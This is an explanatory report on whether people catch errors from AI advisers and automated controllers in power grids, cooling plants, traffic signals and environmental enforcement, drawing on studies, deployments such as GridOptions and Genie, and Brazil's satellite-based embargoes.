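| Study | Participants | Was the AI ever wrong? | Did the study measure whether people followed bad advice? |
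|---|---|---|---|
| Wenskovitch and colleagues | 1 grid engineer | Some advice was unsuitable, but nobody had planned this | No |
| Anderson and colleagues | Grid operations engineering staff | Its solutions usually scored worse than those of a person using it | Not directly |
| Amazu and colleagues | 87, mostly students | The paper describes no errors | No |
| Abbas and colleagues | 47, in the same simulator | The researchers treated its advice as optimal | No |
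| Viebahn and colleagues | 8 grid operators | No | No |
| Srivastava and colleagues | 180 people recruited online | Yes, in 40 per cent of decisions in one phase | Yes |
| *Beyond Recommendations* | Airline pilots | Yes, it ignored traffic at one airport | Yes |

These results are mildly reassuring about the first few days of use. Experts who have just started using an AI adviser do not seem to accept its recommendations automatically, and the engineer who tested ACAT may even have been too sceptical. But all the control-room studies were short, lasting from a few scenarios to a few days, so none could show whether automation bias grows with long use. The samples were also small. If eight operators each received one piece of bad advice and all eight caught it, the true rate of missed errors among operators like them could still be as high as 31 per cent.

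### Assistants built on language models

None of these control-room experiments tested a language model. Utilities and researchers are developing assistants that answer questions about the grid in ordinary prose, but as of October 2026 nobody seems to have published a controlled experiment on how well operators oversee one.

*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) describes several of these assistants. Typically, conventional grid software does the calculations, and the language model interprets the request and presents the answer. One of them, GAIA, is explicitly advisory and leaves the final decision to the human dispatcher. The survey argues that operators need to understand both a recommendation and the assumptions and calculations behind it. That is plausible, but an experiment would have to show whether operators read this information and whether it helps them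 find mistakes.

Software tests are further along than experiments with staff. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, have published the code, prompts and benchmark for an assistant intended for the control rooms of transmission system operators, so other researchers can run the same evaluation on their own grid models. A benchmark like this can show how often an assistant gives a wrong answer, but a utility would also need to know how many of those wrong answers its operators would act on.

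The closest experiments with people come from other fields. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) describes a classroom game in which participants decided how much stock to order. Each participant played three versions. In one, they saw a conventional algorithm's advice directly; in another, a language model mediated between them and the algorithm; and in the third, they could only give the language model guidance. Control-room researchers could copy this design fairly easily by replacing the stock algorithm with load-flow software.

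It is hard to guess whether language models would make oversight better or worse. An operator can ask an assistant what it assumed about the wind, which a bare recommendation does not allow. But a fluent answer may persuade someone who would have questioned a number. Ziadeh and Knoche found that experts who used conversational assistants for data analysis wanted to know how the system had reached its results, while lay people mostly did not ask. This is a hopeful sign for trained operators, though operators who want an explanation may still not notice when it is wrong.

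### The missing experiment

The most useful experiment still missing would follow operators through months of ordinary work with an AI adviser and occasionally plant an error in its advice. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, more than half of them in medicine. Only 51 dealt with the possibility that people change with repeated use of an algorithm.

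They define four effects that a longer trial should measure. The immediate effect compares people who use the tool for the first time with people who have never had it. The habituation effect compares long-term users with first-time users. The global effect compares long-term users with people who have never had the tool, so that

global effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

The skilling effect is the difference in performance between people who lose the tool after long use and people who never had it. Measuring it would show whether operators had lost skills they need when the AI fails.

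Suppose researchers test four groups of water operators after six months on a mix of faults, including some the AI misses. The numbers are invented.

| Group | Share of faults caught |
|---|---|
| Never had the tool | 70% |
| Using the tool for the first time | 80% |
| Have used the tool for six months | 65% |
| Used the tool for six months, then lost it | 55% |

The immediate effect is a gain of 10 percentage points and the habituation effect is a loss of 15, so the global effect is a loss of 5. The skilling effect is a loss of 15. The tool would have looked beneficial in a first-week trial, but the utility would be worse off with it after six months. Nearly all the control-room evidence so far comes from the first week of use.

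Wang and Baiocchi propose a design in which some people always have the tool, some never have it, and the others start or stop using it at different times. They show that switching the tool on and off between decisions can bias the results, because experience with it also affects the decisions people make without it. The 2022 ACAT test alternated in a similar way. Wang and Baiocchi's method assumes that the algorithm stays the same throughout the trial, which would exclude a controller that retrains every day.

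Sample size is a serious obstacle. If a utility with eight operators planted one error per operator per month for six months, it would have only 48 errors to analyse. At 40 recommendations a shift and 20 shifts a month, one recommendation in 800 would contain a planted error, which is suitably rare. If half of the operators had the tool and the two groups together caught about 65 per cent of the errors, the difference between the groups would be uncertain by about 27 percentage points either way. With 60 operators, the uncertainty would fall to about 10 points. Few utilities have 60 operators doing the same job, so several would have to run the trial together.

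Planting errors in simulator sessions avoids the loss of trust that Bainbridge feared from artificial failures in live operation, but people expect trouble in a simulator, so they will probably catch more errors there than on a quiet night shift. If the system only gives advice, errors could be planted in live operation, with a supervisor who knows about them ready to stop the operator's action before it reaches the equipment. That would be more realistic, but it needs careful planning and the operators' agreement, and it would not work for closed-loop control.

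Utilities could collect weaker evidence without planting errors. Amazu and colleagues point out that control systems already record when operators acknowledge alarms and change settings, but companies rarely analyse these logs. If a utility also recorded which displays its operators opened, it could compare their habits before it introduced an AI adviser with their habits a year later. A steady fall in the use of independent displays would give the utility a reason to test its operators, though it would not prove that anyone had missed an error, since experienced users may need fewer displays.

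## How oversight works where AI helps run grids, water, buildings and traffic

Grid companies mostly leave switching to people and use AI to advise them. Some cooling plant owners and traffic departments let software change settings itself. In either case, what a person can check depends on what the screen shows, how much time there is, and what takes over when somebody switches the AI off. Most public information about these systems comes from their owners and suppliers, and very little of it describes a person catching an error.

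### Several plans for tomorrow's grid

The best-documented advisory system in a grid control room is probably TenneT's GridOptions. It is meant to prevent congestion, which occurs when a line would have to carry more power than is safe. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes the first version. It covered nine substations in an area where cheap land had attracted solar parks, and their output strained the regional lines.

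Inside a substation, lines connect to metal bars called busbars, and a switch called a coupler joins or separates two bars. Opening a coupler sends power along different routes, but there are far too many combinations of switch settings for a person to search.

The tool makes its plans on the evening before, when operators can wait about an hour for an answer. It works in five steps:

1. It estimates the power on every line for each permitted arrangement of the nine substations and each period of the next day. It repeats this with one component out of service, as in contingency analysis.
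2. It keeps arrangements that stay within the limits for long stretches of the day.
3. It strings these together into plans for the whole day and searches for the ones with the lowest cost.
4. It groups similar plans and keeps the best from each group, usually 20 to 30 in all.
5. It recalculates those plans with the more exact simulator that operators already use.

The cost in step 3 is a weighted sum, roughly

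cost = w₁ × line load + w₂ × line load after a failure + w₃ × switching times + w₄ × open couplers + w₅ × amount of switching

The program draws many sets of weights at random and finds the best plans for each set, so the final list contains plans that suit different priorities. The operator decides which priorities matter that day.

For each plan, the screen shows the highest line load in each period, with and without a failure, and how many substations have to change. Yellow and red mark loads above the warning thresholds. Operators can open the detailed calculation for any hour and a drawing of each substation, and see which switches cannot be operated remotely.

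Suppose, with invented numbers, that keeping every coupler closed would leave a line at 108 per cent of its limit for four hours if another line failed. Plan B changes two substations in the morning and lowers the load to 96 per cent. Plan C changes four substations at three different times and lowers it to 88 per cent. The operator chooses plan C because a crew is working at one of plan B's substations, information the tool lacks. If the tool had offered only plan B, the operator would have had to reject it and find an alternative alone.

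Although TenneT describes GridOptions as AI, the first version seems to have contained no neural network. It searched through ordinary load calculations, and Viebahn and colleagues mention machine learning only as a way to make later versions faster. This makes its output unusually easy to check, because an engineer can rerun any plan in the simulator. Experience with GridOptions may therefore be of little use for judging how well people could oversee a learned controller.

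TenneT also limited the tool in its first deployment. Calculating new plans every day took too long, and operators have to understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before they can use it, so the tool tested the same shortlist of plans against each day's forecast. The idea was to update the list perhaps once a month, after going through new plans with the operators. This lets operators do much of the checking at a quieter time, and once they have seen a plan on many days, they are more likely to notice when it doesn't suit that day's conditions. But the best plan for an unusual day may not be on the list.

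Viebahn and colleagues report that simple plans often cut the load on congested lines by 10 to 20 per cent. This is TenneT's own figure, and they left the detailed analysis for another article. They note that forecast data usually contain errors, but they also left for later a comparison of the plans with real-time measurements. The final simulation uses the same forecast as the plans, so it would not reveal a wrong forecast.

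In 2025, Leyli-abadi and colleagues listed several other gaps. GridOptions was still a standalone tool that gave no measure of its uncertainty or reliability. Operators could not enter their own plan and compare it with the recommended ones. TenneT still had to carry out a comprehensive risk assessment. Other tools of this kind seem to have similar problems. In a benchmarking study, NESO, which operates Great Britain's electricity system, found that these tools were not integrated with grid companies' control systems and had interfaces that were underdeveloped for control rooms.

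A standalone tool can't switch anything itself, which is an advantage for oversight. At TenneT, even routine switching requires operators to coordinate with people on site, so a bad plan would be carried out only if several people failed to stop it.

### An overload that the forecast missed

For *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (2025), Koster watched eight operators during two half-shifts in one of TenneT's regional control rooms, and asked four of them about their reasoning when they were not busy.

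During these sessions, an operator saw the load on part of the grid rise to 110 per cent, although the forecast showed no congestion there. The operator looked for nearby equipment that could provide relief but did not intervene yet. At 120 per cent, alarms confirmed that the problem was serious. The operator tested two ways to reroute the power in a simulation of the live grid and found that neither was enough. Getting producers to reduce their output would have taken too long.

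The operator then tested isolating a section of the grid. This would end the overload but leave the grid without a backup if another component failed. The operator accepted that risk, had a colleague carry out the switching, and arranged for two producers to cut their output as a longer-term solution. While waiting for the cuts to take effect, the operator looked for the cause and found that a facility that had declared it would produce nothing was producing 70 megawatts.

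This is a good example of human oversight of a forecast because the operator had live measurements as an independent source, a way to test remedies before using them, and the authority to act. Koster found that operators routinely cross-checked their systems before making a decision, partly because they were responsible for it.

No AI recommendation helped in this case. GridOptions was at an early stage of development, and it takes its data from the forecasting software, so its plans would presumably have included the same false zero. Operators also find out about this kind of error, because it can set off an overload alarm. If the facility had instead declared 70 megawatts and produced none, they might have rearranged substations to prevent congestion that was never going to happen, with no alarm to alert them that the work was unnecessary.

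Checking took a lot of effort. The forecasts ran only every one to three hours and gave no reasons for the problems they predicted. Each operator had six screens of their own, and the information needed to find the cause was spread over several programs. Under pressure, operators sometimes watched only the bars showing line loads, so they probably would not have read a long explanation from an AI system. However, the study covers the equivalent of a single working day, and the operators knew they were being observed.

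### Checking a day ahead, within the day and in real time

In *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) draw on two control-room sessions in which they watched operators and listened to them think aloud. They found that forecast uncertainty falls as real time approaches, while time pressure rises. The sessions describe this pattern but do not measure its size. The researchers use it to propose a different way of working for each stage.

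A day ahead, weather forecasts may differ on where congestion will occur and how bad it will be. It is too early to commit to a plan, but the operator has time to question the assumptions behind it. The operator would ask the AI for plans based on two different forecasts, then have it test each plan against the other forecast.

Within the day, the operator would build a plan in layers, with later actions ready to handle any congestion the earlier ones leave. The software would rerun the plan whenever the forecast changed and alert the operator if the plan no longer worked. The main judgment at this stage is how much cost, complexity and risk to accept.

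In real time, the operator would limit the search to the affected area, keep the calculation under five minutes, and then choose one plan. The operator has little time to study alternatives but can soon see from live measurements whether the action has worked.

Operators therefore have less time to check a plan as the forecast becomes more reliable. It makes sense for them to study plans early, so that later they only need to check whether a familiar plan suits the current measurements. If a new plan takes 20 minutes to understand and a familiar one takes three minutes to check, an operator with ten minutes left can properly check only the familiar one. TenneT's fixed shortlist probably helps for the same reason.

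The unexpected overload also shows that uncertainty is low in real time but not absent. The operator could see the load but did not know why it was high. The cause affects how long the problem will last and whether the same fix will work again an hour later.

In GridOptions as deployed, information goes only from the tool to the operator. The screen on which operators could steer the search and compare the results is still a prototype. It would give operators more control, but it could also reinforce their mistakes. If an operator blames the wrong part of the grid and tells the AI to search only there, the AI will return plans that fit the wrong diagnosis.

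### Language models and maintenance requests in California

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of California's high-voltage grid, uses a language-model assistant for paperwork that affects the grid a day or more later. Companies that want to take a line or power station out of service send CAISO a request for what the industry calls an outage, although customers usually keep their power. If a request contains an error, engineers may plan for equipment that will not be available.

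Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan's *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* describes CAISO's plans for Genie, an assistant from the software company OATI. Genie was to look for anomalies in new requests, identify the parts of the grid they would affect, and recommend next steps based on procedures and similar past events. Operators were to treat its suggestions as advice and make the final decision themselves.

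Genie can also answer questions. It searches for relevant documents, and the language model then answers from them, with references. This reduces the risk of invented answers, and a reviewer can check an answer against the cited procedure. But if the search misses the most important document, the advice may be wrong even if every reference is correct.

According to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*, staff began by testing four parts of the system separately, including one that searched for keywords and one that found similar past requests. This is a sensible way to find which part causes an error. The first measure of success was whether Genie reduced the time staff spent on reviews, but CAISO was still working out how long a review took without it.

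The most recent account is *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, a 2026 article by Khuhro, an executive at the supplier, OATI. Khuhro says that Genie is now in daily use and analyses more than 500 requests each night in under eight minutes, which works out to about one second per request. According to Khuhro, CAISO, which coordinates reliability for much of the western United States, receives more than 700 new requests a day, and reviewing them takes about 40 hours of staff time, which works out to roughly three and a half minutes each.

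Reviewers reportedly see the evidence behind each recommendation and keep final authority. Khuhro also describes agents that start work without being asked, but they only analyse, monitor and advise. The article gives no figures for how often Genie or the reviewers miss a faulty request. When someone asked about missed events at a conference panel, the panellists recommended comparing AI with older methods, validating each use separately, and keeping people as a second check.

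Whether human reviewers catch the errors Genie misses depends on what they do with requests it has not flagged. In an invented example, 14 of 700 requests contain a serious error, and reviewers working alone find 80 per cent of them, or about 11. Genie flags 10 of the 14, and the reviewers confirm all 10. The table shows what happens to the other four.

| How reviewers treat unflagged requests | Share of remaining errors they find | Total found, out of 14 |
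|---|---|---|
| Read them as carefully as before | 80% | 13.2 |
| Read them more quickly | 30% | 11.2 |
| Skim them | 10% | 10.4 |

Genie improves the result only if reviewers still find more than 30 per cent of the errors it missed. Time saved is therefore a risky first measure of success, because the easiest way for reviewers to save time is to skim whatever the system has not flagged. CAISO could check for this by having an expert review a sample of unflagged requests in full.

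If Genie were switched off, staff would have to go back to reviewing everything by hand, which works only while CAISO has enough people who still know how. If CAISO used the saved hours to reduce staff, it would gradually lose this fallback, even though the rule about final authority hadn't changed.

### The national laboratory's eGridGPT

Researchers at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (now the National Laboratory of the Rockies) want to bring language models closer to live decisions. In *eGridGPT*, Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024) describe a system that would read operating procedures, suggest actions and test them on a digital twin, a physics-based simulation of the grid. The operator would then decide what to do. They point out that one set of American reliability standards runs to 1,926 pages, which nobody can search by hand in an emergency.

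The eGridGPT paper gives two reasons for leaving the decision to a person. The software is not legally accountable, and it cannot carry out its suggestions automatically. The first reason determines who answers for a mistake, and the second prevents the software from acting alone, but neither makes the operator more likely to notice bad advice. The digital twin, which simulates the grid, is more useful for that. If it has the right data, it can show that a convincing suggestion would overload a line.

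The 2024 report tested a language model on a much narrower task, matching equipment that grid companies often name differently in their real-time and planning models. The researchers then simulated a grid event with the converted model, and the results closely matched those from the real-time model. This work is useful and has a clear check on the answer, but it doesn't show that operators can safely use the system's advice during an emergency.

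*Control Room of the Future*, a June presentation (Choi, 2026), shows an alarm dashboard that runs on the utility's own computers. It also lists obstacles to wider use. Grid data are confidential, so there is little to train a model on, and rare emergencies may be unlike anything in the training data. A language model also produces probable answers, which may break the physical laws the grid obeys. Khuhro reports a warning from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US research centre, that language models invent types of data and sometimes ignore instructions. A conventional simulator can catch some of these errors, but it needs current data.

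### Cooling plants that act for themselves

None of the grid tools above can change the grid without a person, but Google's data-centre cooling system can adjust the cooling on its own. In the design that Gamble and Gao described in 2018, a cloud-based AI received readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes and chose an action within its own limits. The data centre's local control software then checked the command against a second set of limits before applying it.

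At that rate, the system made 288 decisions a day. Staff could leave AI mode, but otherwise they influenced these decisions mainly through the limits they had set beforehand. Google kept the AI within a narrower range than the equipment allowed, giving up some savings for reliability. The company claimed average energy savings of around 30 per cent after some months of use.

Conventional rules also took over automatically if the AI failed or lost its connection, so nobody had to remember how to run the plant by hand. This is an advantage over an assistant like Genie, whose fallback depends on staff time and skill. But staff still needed some sign that it was time to leave AI mode.

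The later commercial trials with Trane give outsiders better evidence of energy savings than Google's announcement does, because Luo and colleagues explained their method and compared the AI with the existing controller. The trials provide less evidence about human oversight. The public evidence about Google's own data centres still comes largely from the company.

Gamble and Gao did not report how often staff left AI mode, or why. Like any override rate, the exit rate would be hard to interpret without the reason for each exit and a record of faults.

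### Pumps and traffic lights

Researchers at the University of Alberta reported in 2023 that they had used reinforcement-learning methods to predict sensor readings at a drinking-water plant in Canada. The system did not control the plant, but they presented it as a step towards automating treatment. It predicted better when it kept learning during use than when training stopped beforehand. Freezing a version so that engineers can test it may therefore make its predictions less accurate.

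If such a system were switched off, the plant's controls would keep working as before, but a learned pump controller needs a fallback. Many waterworks already have one: simple rules that start a pump when a tank falls below one level and stop it at another. Like a safety filter, these rules don't help if they rely on the same stuck sensor as the controller.

Cities use AI both to recommend changes to traffic lights and to control the lights directly. Google's Green Light project estimates traffic patterns from Google Maps data and recommends changes to signal timing. City engineers decide whether to adopt them and can take days to do so, because the old timing stays in place until they act. In 2023, Google said early results showed potential for up to 30 per cent fewer stops and 10 per cent lower emissions at junctions. These were the company's own estimates of the effects on traffic, and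 they do not measure how well engineers filter out bad recommendations.

Surtrac, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed and tested in Pittsburgh from 2012, adjusts traffic signals by itself. Software at each junction plans green times from the vehicles detected there, shares the plan with neighbouring junctions, and updates it within seconds. Engineers can't review these decisions before they take effect, but they can set limits, such as a minimum time for pedestrians to cross, and later compare waiting times with those under the old signals.

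The most serious error is giving a green light to two crossing streams of traffic, and catching it doesn't depend on an engineer. American signal cabinets contain a separate device that detects conflicting greens and switches the junction to flashing lights. The device is simple and needs no information about how the AI reached its decision. However, it can't detect a timing plan that is safe but unfair, such as one that makes pedestrians wait too long so that cars can keep moving. Engineers or residents have to find that in records of waiting times, and those records need to include pedestrians, whom vehicle detectors do not count.

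### What people have observed and what owners assert

The table compares the systems by what a person can do while they are in use.

| System | Who acts | What the person sees | Time to check | If the AI is off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GridOptions | Grid operators | Several plans, line loads and switching steps | Hours for day-ahead plans | Operators make their own plans |
| Genie at CAISO | Staff who review requests | Flags, reports and cited documents | Usually hours, less for urgent requests | Staff review requests by hand |
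| Google's 2018 cooling design | The AI, within limits | The state of the plant | Five minutes between decisions | Conventional rules take over |
| Green Light | City engineers | Recommended signal timings | As long as they choose | Existing timings continue |
| Surtrac | The AI, within limits | Traffic and signal status | Seconds between decisions | Conventional signal control takes over |

The strongest observation of oversight in use comes from TenneT, where Koster saw an operator find a forecasting error and work around it. But the forecast was conventional, and TenneT's usability test of GridOptions contained no bad advice for operators to catch. The evidence is also not fully independent, because TenneT hosted the research and its staff helped write the later paper.

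For the other systems, the owners and suppliers mainly describe what people have the authority to do. CAISO's reviewers may reject a suggestion, Google's staff may leave AI mode, and city engineers may refuse a new signal plan. There is no particular reason to doubt these accounts, but they don't show how often people use these powers or whether they use them in the right cases.

The automatic safeguards are easier to verify than human oversight. An engineer can send a forbidden command to see whether the local control software blocks it, or disconnect the AI to see whether the fallback starts. Testing a person takes longer, but owners could publish useful figures from ordinary operation. CAISO could report how many errors its reviewers found in requests that Genie had not flagged. TenneT could record which plans operators rejected and whether later measurements supported those decisions,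 and a city could do the same for signal timings.

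## How people check AI that detects pollution, deforestation and illegal land use

Environmental inspectors usually have days to check an alert and can visit the site, so false alarms are fairly easy to catch. Breaches that a system misses are much harder to find, because agencies seldom inspect a site without an alert. The EU's AI Act does not require such inspections, since it leaves most environmental monitoring outside its high-risk class.

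### From an image to a penalty

Alerts about manure, methane and cleared forest go through similar steps, and each step allows its own kinds of error.

| Step | What can go wrong | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite image | Cloud hides the site, or nobody ordered an image of it | An image from another day, or a report from a neighbour |
| Model score | The model takes a shrub for manure, or scores a real breach too low | Desk review for false alarms, visits to unflagged sites for missed breaches |
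| Analyst review | The analyst discards a real breach | Visits to a sample of discarded alerts |
| Site visit | The inspector comes too late or cannot see the field from the road | Older satellite images |
| Legal decision and penalty | The owner had a permit, or the penalty hits the wrong person or plot | Permit records, the land register, the owner's appeal |

Images can show whether trees are gone, but finding out whether the owner had a permit requires the permit register, so even a very accurate image model removes only some errors. An inspector can still correct a false alarm, and an owner can appeal against a penalty. But if the model gives a real breach a low score, no inspection or appeal follows.

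### 2,880 alerts and 100 missed breaches

Suppose an agency watches 100,000 sites, of which 1,000 break the law. Its model finds 90 per cent of the breaches and clears 98 per cent of the compliant sites. So it flags 900 real breaches and 1,980 of the 99,000 compliant sites. That makes 2,880 alerts, of which about 31 per cent are correct.

The model is still very useful. Inspectors who chose sites at random would need about 100 visits to find one breach, but with the alerts they need about three. The supplier could truthfully advertise an accuracy of 98 per cent, because the model is right about 97,920 of the 100,000 sites, although a model that never raised an alert would be 99 per cent accurate. A buyer who saw the 98 per cent figure might not expect two in three alerts to be wrong.

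The other 100 breaches are among the 97,120 unflagged sites. If inspectors visited 500 of those sites at random, they would find about half a breach on average, with a 60 per cent chance of finding none. Finding none would tell them little, because at the usual 95 per cent confidence level it would be compatible with as many as 580 missed breaches. If there were that many, the model would be finding only 61 per cent of all breaches.

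A stratified sample, which draws separately from different groups of sites, does better. Suppose 2,000 sites scored just below the alert threshold, and these contain 60 of the 100 missed breaches. If inspectors make 300 of their 500 visits there, they will find about nine breaches. Each visit represents 6.7 sites, so the agency would estimate that the group contains about 60 missed breaches. The remaining 200 visits, spread over 95,120 low-scoring sites, will almost certainly find nothing. The agency then knows a fair amount about breaches at sites just below the threshold, but very little about those at sites with much lower scores, including any type of breach the model never learned to recognise.

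Complaints can help with those, because a neighbour who smells manure complains without knowing the model's score. If complaints led to 20 confirmed breaches and the model had flagged 18 of them, that would support the 90 per cent figure, but only roughly, because breaches that people notice from the road may also be easier to see from space.

### How selective visits distort the next model

Inspection results often become training data for the next version of a model. Suppose that a model finds 95 per cent of 800 breaches on open ground and 70 per cent of 200 breaches partly under trees. It finds 760 of the first kind and 140 of the second, or 900 of the 1,000 in total.

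If the agency visits only flagged sites and labels all the others compliant when it retrains the model, it will mislabel 100 real breaches. These include 5 per cent of the breaches on open ground but 30 per cent of those under trees. The new model will probably flag fewer sites under trees, so the following year's records will contain fewer breaches there.

The agency may not notice this decline. Precision could even rise, because the model no longer flags the difficult cases. If the agency tests the model against its own inspection records, the model will seem to have found every breach, because the agency knows only about the breaches the model flagged.

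Leaving unvisited sites out of the training data avoids false labels, but it doesn't give the model examples of the breaches it missed. Random visits to unflagged sites provide those examples because the model doesn't influence which sites are chosen. The agency has to weight the results, since each of 500 random visits represents about 194 unflagged sites, while a visit to a flagged site represents only that site. It should also keep some of the random results out of training to test the model. Each sample contains so few breaches that several agencies may need to pool their results.

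Random visits are hard to justify to a manager because 500 of them would find half a breach on average, while 500 visits to flagged sites would find about 156. Checking images of unflagged sites by eye is cheaper, but it finds only breaches that are visible in the image.

### Two groups of inspectors in Wisconsin

In the Wisconsin manure trial, the state's Department of Natural Resources screened alerts at a desk before anyone followed them up, while volunteers from an advocacy group, the Environmental Law and Policy Center, went straight to the sites. Rothbacher and colleagues gave the group 536 alerts, chosen for their high scores and their distance from a volunteer. The volunteers visited 383 sites, usually within a day, but could see the field from a public road at only 284. They found manure at 93 of these, about a third. The visits took 175 hours, a little under two hours for each confirmed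 case.

Both organisations confirmed about 35 per cent of the alerts that scored above 0.8, and fewer than 10 per cent of those between 0.5 and 0.6. Among the alerts that passed the department's desk review, however, low-scoring ones were correct as often as high-scoring ones. The reviewers evidently used information that the score did not contain, which is good evidence that human review added something. The evidence on what they wrongly discarded is weaker, because the only check was the small group of alerts that volunteers visited and the department did not.

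Site visits are not perfectly reliable either. Only five sites had visits or follow-up from both organisations, and the two agreed on four. At the fifth, the department confirmed manure but the volunteer saw only snow, which may have fallen since.

When judging legality, the department had to decide whether to believe farmers' explanations. In 27 of its 64 confirmed cases, the manure had reportedly been on the field since before the ban began. The researchers checked older satellite images and confirmed this for at least 18. Another 23 cases came from small, exempt farms. One specialist worked this out because the manure was solid, while the only large farm in the area produced liquid manure. The model's scores hardly differed between legal and illegal spreading, so a higher threshold would not have separated them.

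The volunteers also visited the sites of 87 alerts that scored below the department's threshold of 0.5, and found manure much less often than at sites with high scores. These visits are a useful check on low-scoring alerts, but not on fields without any alert. The model depends heavily on snow to make manure visible, and snow cover was below average that winter. It could have missed a lot of spreading on bare ground, and the results would not show it.

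### Brazil's remote embargoes

In Wisconsin, nobody faced a penalty until a specialist had followed up the alert. Ibama, Brazil's federal environmental agency, often acts without visiting the site. When it detects illegal clearing, it can impose an embargo, which bans commercial use of the cleared land. Banks then refuse loans for the area, and slaughterhouses and grain traders may stop buying from it. Mongabay's *Brazil bill aims to ban satellite tool used to slow Amazon deforestation* (2026) reports that Ibama imposes about 4,000 embargoes a year in the Amazon, around half of them without a visit.

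Ibama described its method to the Senate in a technical note attached to a letter from the environment ministry (Ministério do Meio Ambiente e Mudança do Clima, *Ofício nº 32/2026/MMA*, 2026). Ibama starts with PRODES, the national space research institute's map of cleared forest. It then looks for a clearing permit and compares the area with the rural land register, in which owners declare their own boundaries. Finally, it publishes a notice that may cover many plots in a municipality. The notices it had published in five states affected 3,830 properties and about 58,000 hectares, an average of 15 hectares per property.

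PRODES relies on specialists who interpret the images by eye, so these embargoes are a better test of remote evidence than of AI. Ibama says a study of the state of Mato Grosso in 2014 found the map 94.5 per cent accurate overall. It also cites error rates of 7 per cent for omission and 1.5 per cent for inclusion, but does not define the inclusion rate. If 1.5 per cent of the mapped clearings are false, about 57 of the 3,830 properties would be embargoed by mistake. If 1.5 per cent of intact forest is mapped as cleared, the number could be far higher, because most of the forest is intact. Neither estimate covers missing permits or wrong boundaries.

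Remote action is still easier to defend in the Amazon than it would be in Wisconsin. Around 90 per cent of forest clearing in the Amazon is illegal, according to Mongabay, so a correct detection is strong evidence of a breach even before Ibama looks for a permit. Only 17 per cent of the manure that the Wisconsin department confirmed was illegal.

#### Whether the embargoes reduce deforestation

Deforestation in the Amazon has halved since President Lula took office in 2023, and supporters of remote embargoes credit them with much of the decline. But the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime's *Artificial Intelligence for Environmental Crime Enforcement* (2026) links falling deforestation to Brasil MAIS, a federal police programme that uses AI to find clearing and mining in satellite images. Neither account separates the effects of the embargoes and Brasil MAIS from each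 other or from those of other policy changes.

The timing also suggests that detection was not enough. Ibama began remote embargoes in 2016 and the police started Brasil MAIS in 2020, yet Ibama describes 2018 to 2022 as years of high deforestation. The government that took over in 2023 used the embargoes more intensively. This plausibly helped, because an embargo costs the owner money at once, whereas a representative of the environmental agents' association says offenders usually pay less than 5 per cent of the value of their fines.

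Ibama chose municipalities for the collective embargoes mainly from official lists, and one way onto the priority list is to lose at least 80 square kilometres of forest in the latest year. Researchers could run a better test by comparing municipalities just above and just below that threshold, but they would have to account for any other measures that come with being listed.

#### How owners can contest an embargo

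An embargo takes effect before the owner can reply. The owner can then send Ibama documents, photographs and expert reports, dispute the boundary, or apply to have the embargo lifted. Ibama publishes the exact perimeters of embargoed areas on a public map, so owners can see what they have to disprove.

Landowners may not know they have anything to disprove. According to a Senado Federal record, critics at a Senate hearing complained that Ibama had embargoed more than 4,000 properties by public notice, without notifying each owner and often without checking in the field. Senator Hamilton Mourão adds that an embargo blocks sales even when the present owner did not clear the land. Ibama answers that the duty to restore the forest stays with the land, and that it often can't identify or reach the occupants. The first answer has some force, but the second is weaker for land in the register, because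 Ibama can look up who declared it.

Some owners went to court. In October 2025 the Supreme Court suspended more than 20 of these cases, and in November it clarified that this also suspended the rulings in them. Ibama may continue with embargoes if each owner gets a chance to respond, even if that chance comes later. For now, owners in those cases must rely mainly on the agency that imposed the embargo to correct it.

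The lower house of Brazil's Congress voted on 20 May 2026 to restrict land embargoes imposed remotely using satellite data. Mongabay's *Brazil Congress passes bill to bar use of Amazon deforestation satellite tool* (2026) says inspectors would have to confirm clearing on the ground. Mongabay's April report says Ibama, the federal environmental agency, would have to notify owners and hear their defence before imposing an embargo. By August the bill was with the Senate's justice committee, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2564, de 2025* (2026).

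The two requirements would catch different errors. A visit would show that an analyst had misread an image, while a letter to the owner could reveal a permit or a wrong boundary. If the map is as accurate as Ibama says, letters would probably correct more mistakes than visits, and at much lower cost. But a warning gives an offender time to sell the timber or turn the land into pasture. Ibama could avoid this by imposing the embargo at once, writing to the registered owner the same day and committing to answer any objection by a deadline.

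Ibama's director of environmental protection says an embargo costs about 50 reais per hectare with a visit and 3.54 reais without. If remote embargoes cover half of the 500,000 hectares embargoed each year, visiting those sites as well would cost roughly 12 million reais more, or a little over $2 million. The true cost may be higher, because inspectors presumably visit the easier places now. Even so, delay and danger seem better arguments than cost against compulsory visits. Ibama has about 750 inspectors for the whole country, and in March 2025 a group of 30 people ambushed five agents during an operation against illegal logging.

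Marina Silva, a former environment minister, compared the bill to making speeding fines valid only if a police officer issues them in person. Speed cameras and satellites can both detect an offence, but the comparison fails when it comes to finding the offender, because a speed camera photographs the number plate while a satellite image does not show who cleared the land.

In November 2026 a Senate committee backed a different bill, under which automated systems could not be the only basis for an embargo. Folha Popular's *Avança projeto que prevê uso de IA e drones na proteção ambiental* reports that a person would first have to validate the evidence, and that the system would have to allow wrong data to be corrected. Validation might change little for embargoes based on PRODES, because people already interpret those images. It would matter more where software interprets the data. Inea (2025),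 the environment agency of Rio de Janeiro state, already defines its technical report as a document that software generates from remote-sensing data.

### Methane alerts without an answer

The United Nations methane service has no inspectors and cannot impose penalties. After it notifies a government or company, it depends on the recipient to find the leak.

The analysts who check the plumes flagged by the model also find some that it missed. According to Singh, in *The Methane AI That Actually Works*, the UN Environment Programme reported in July 2026 that its AI had flagged 80 to 85 per cent of confirmed plumes before expert review. Analysts therefore found the other 15 to 20 per cent without its help. Few monitoring programmes publish such a figure. It leaves out plumes that both the model and the analysts missed, which may be why the same type of model found only two-thirds of plumes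 in the test on 200 full satellite scenes.

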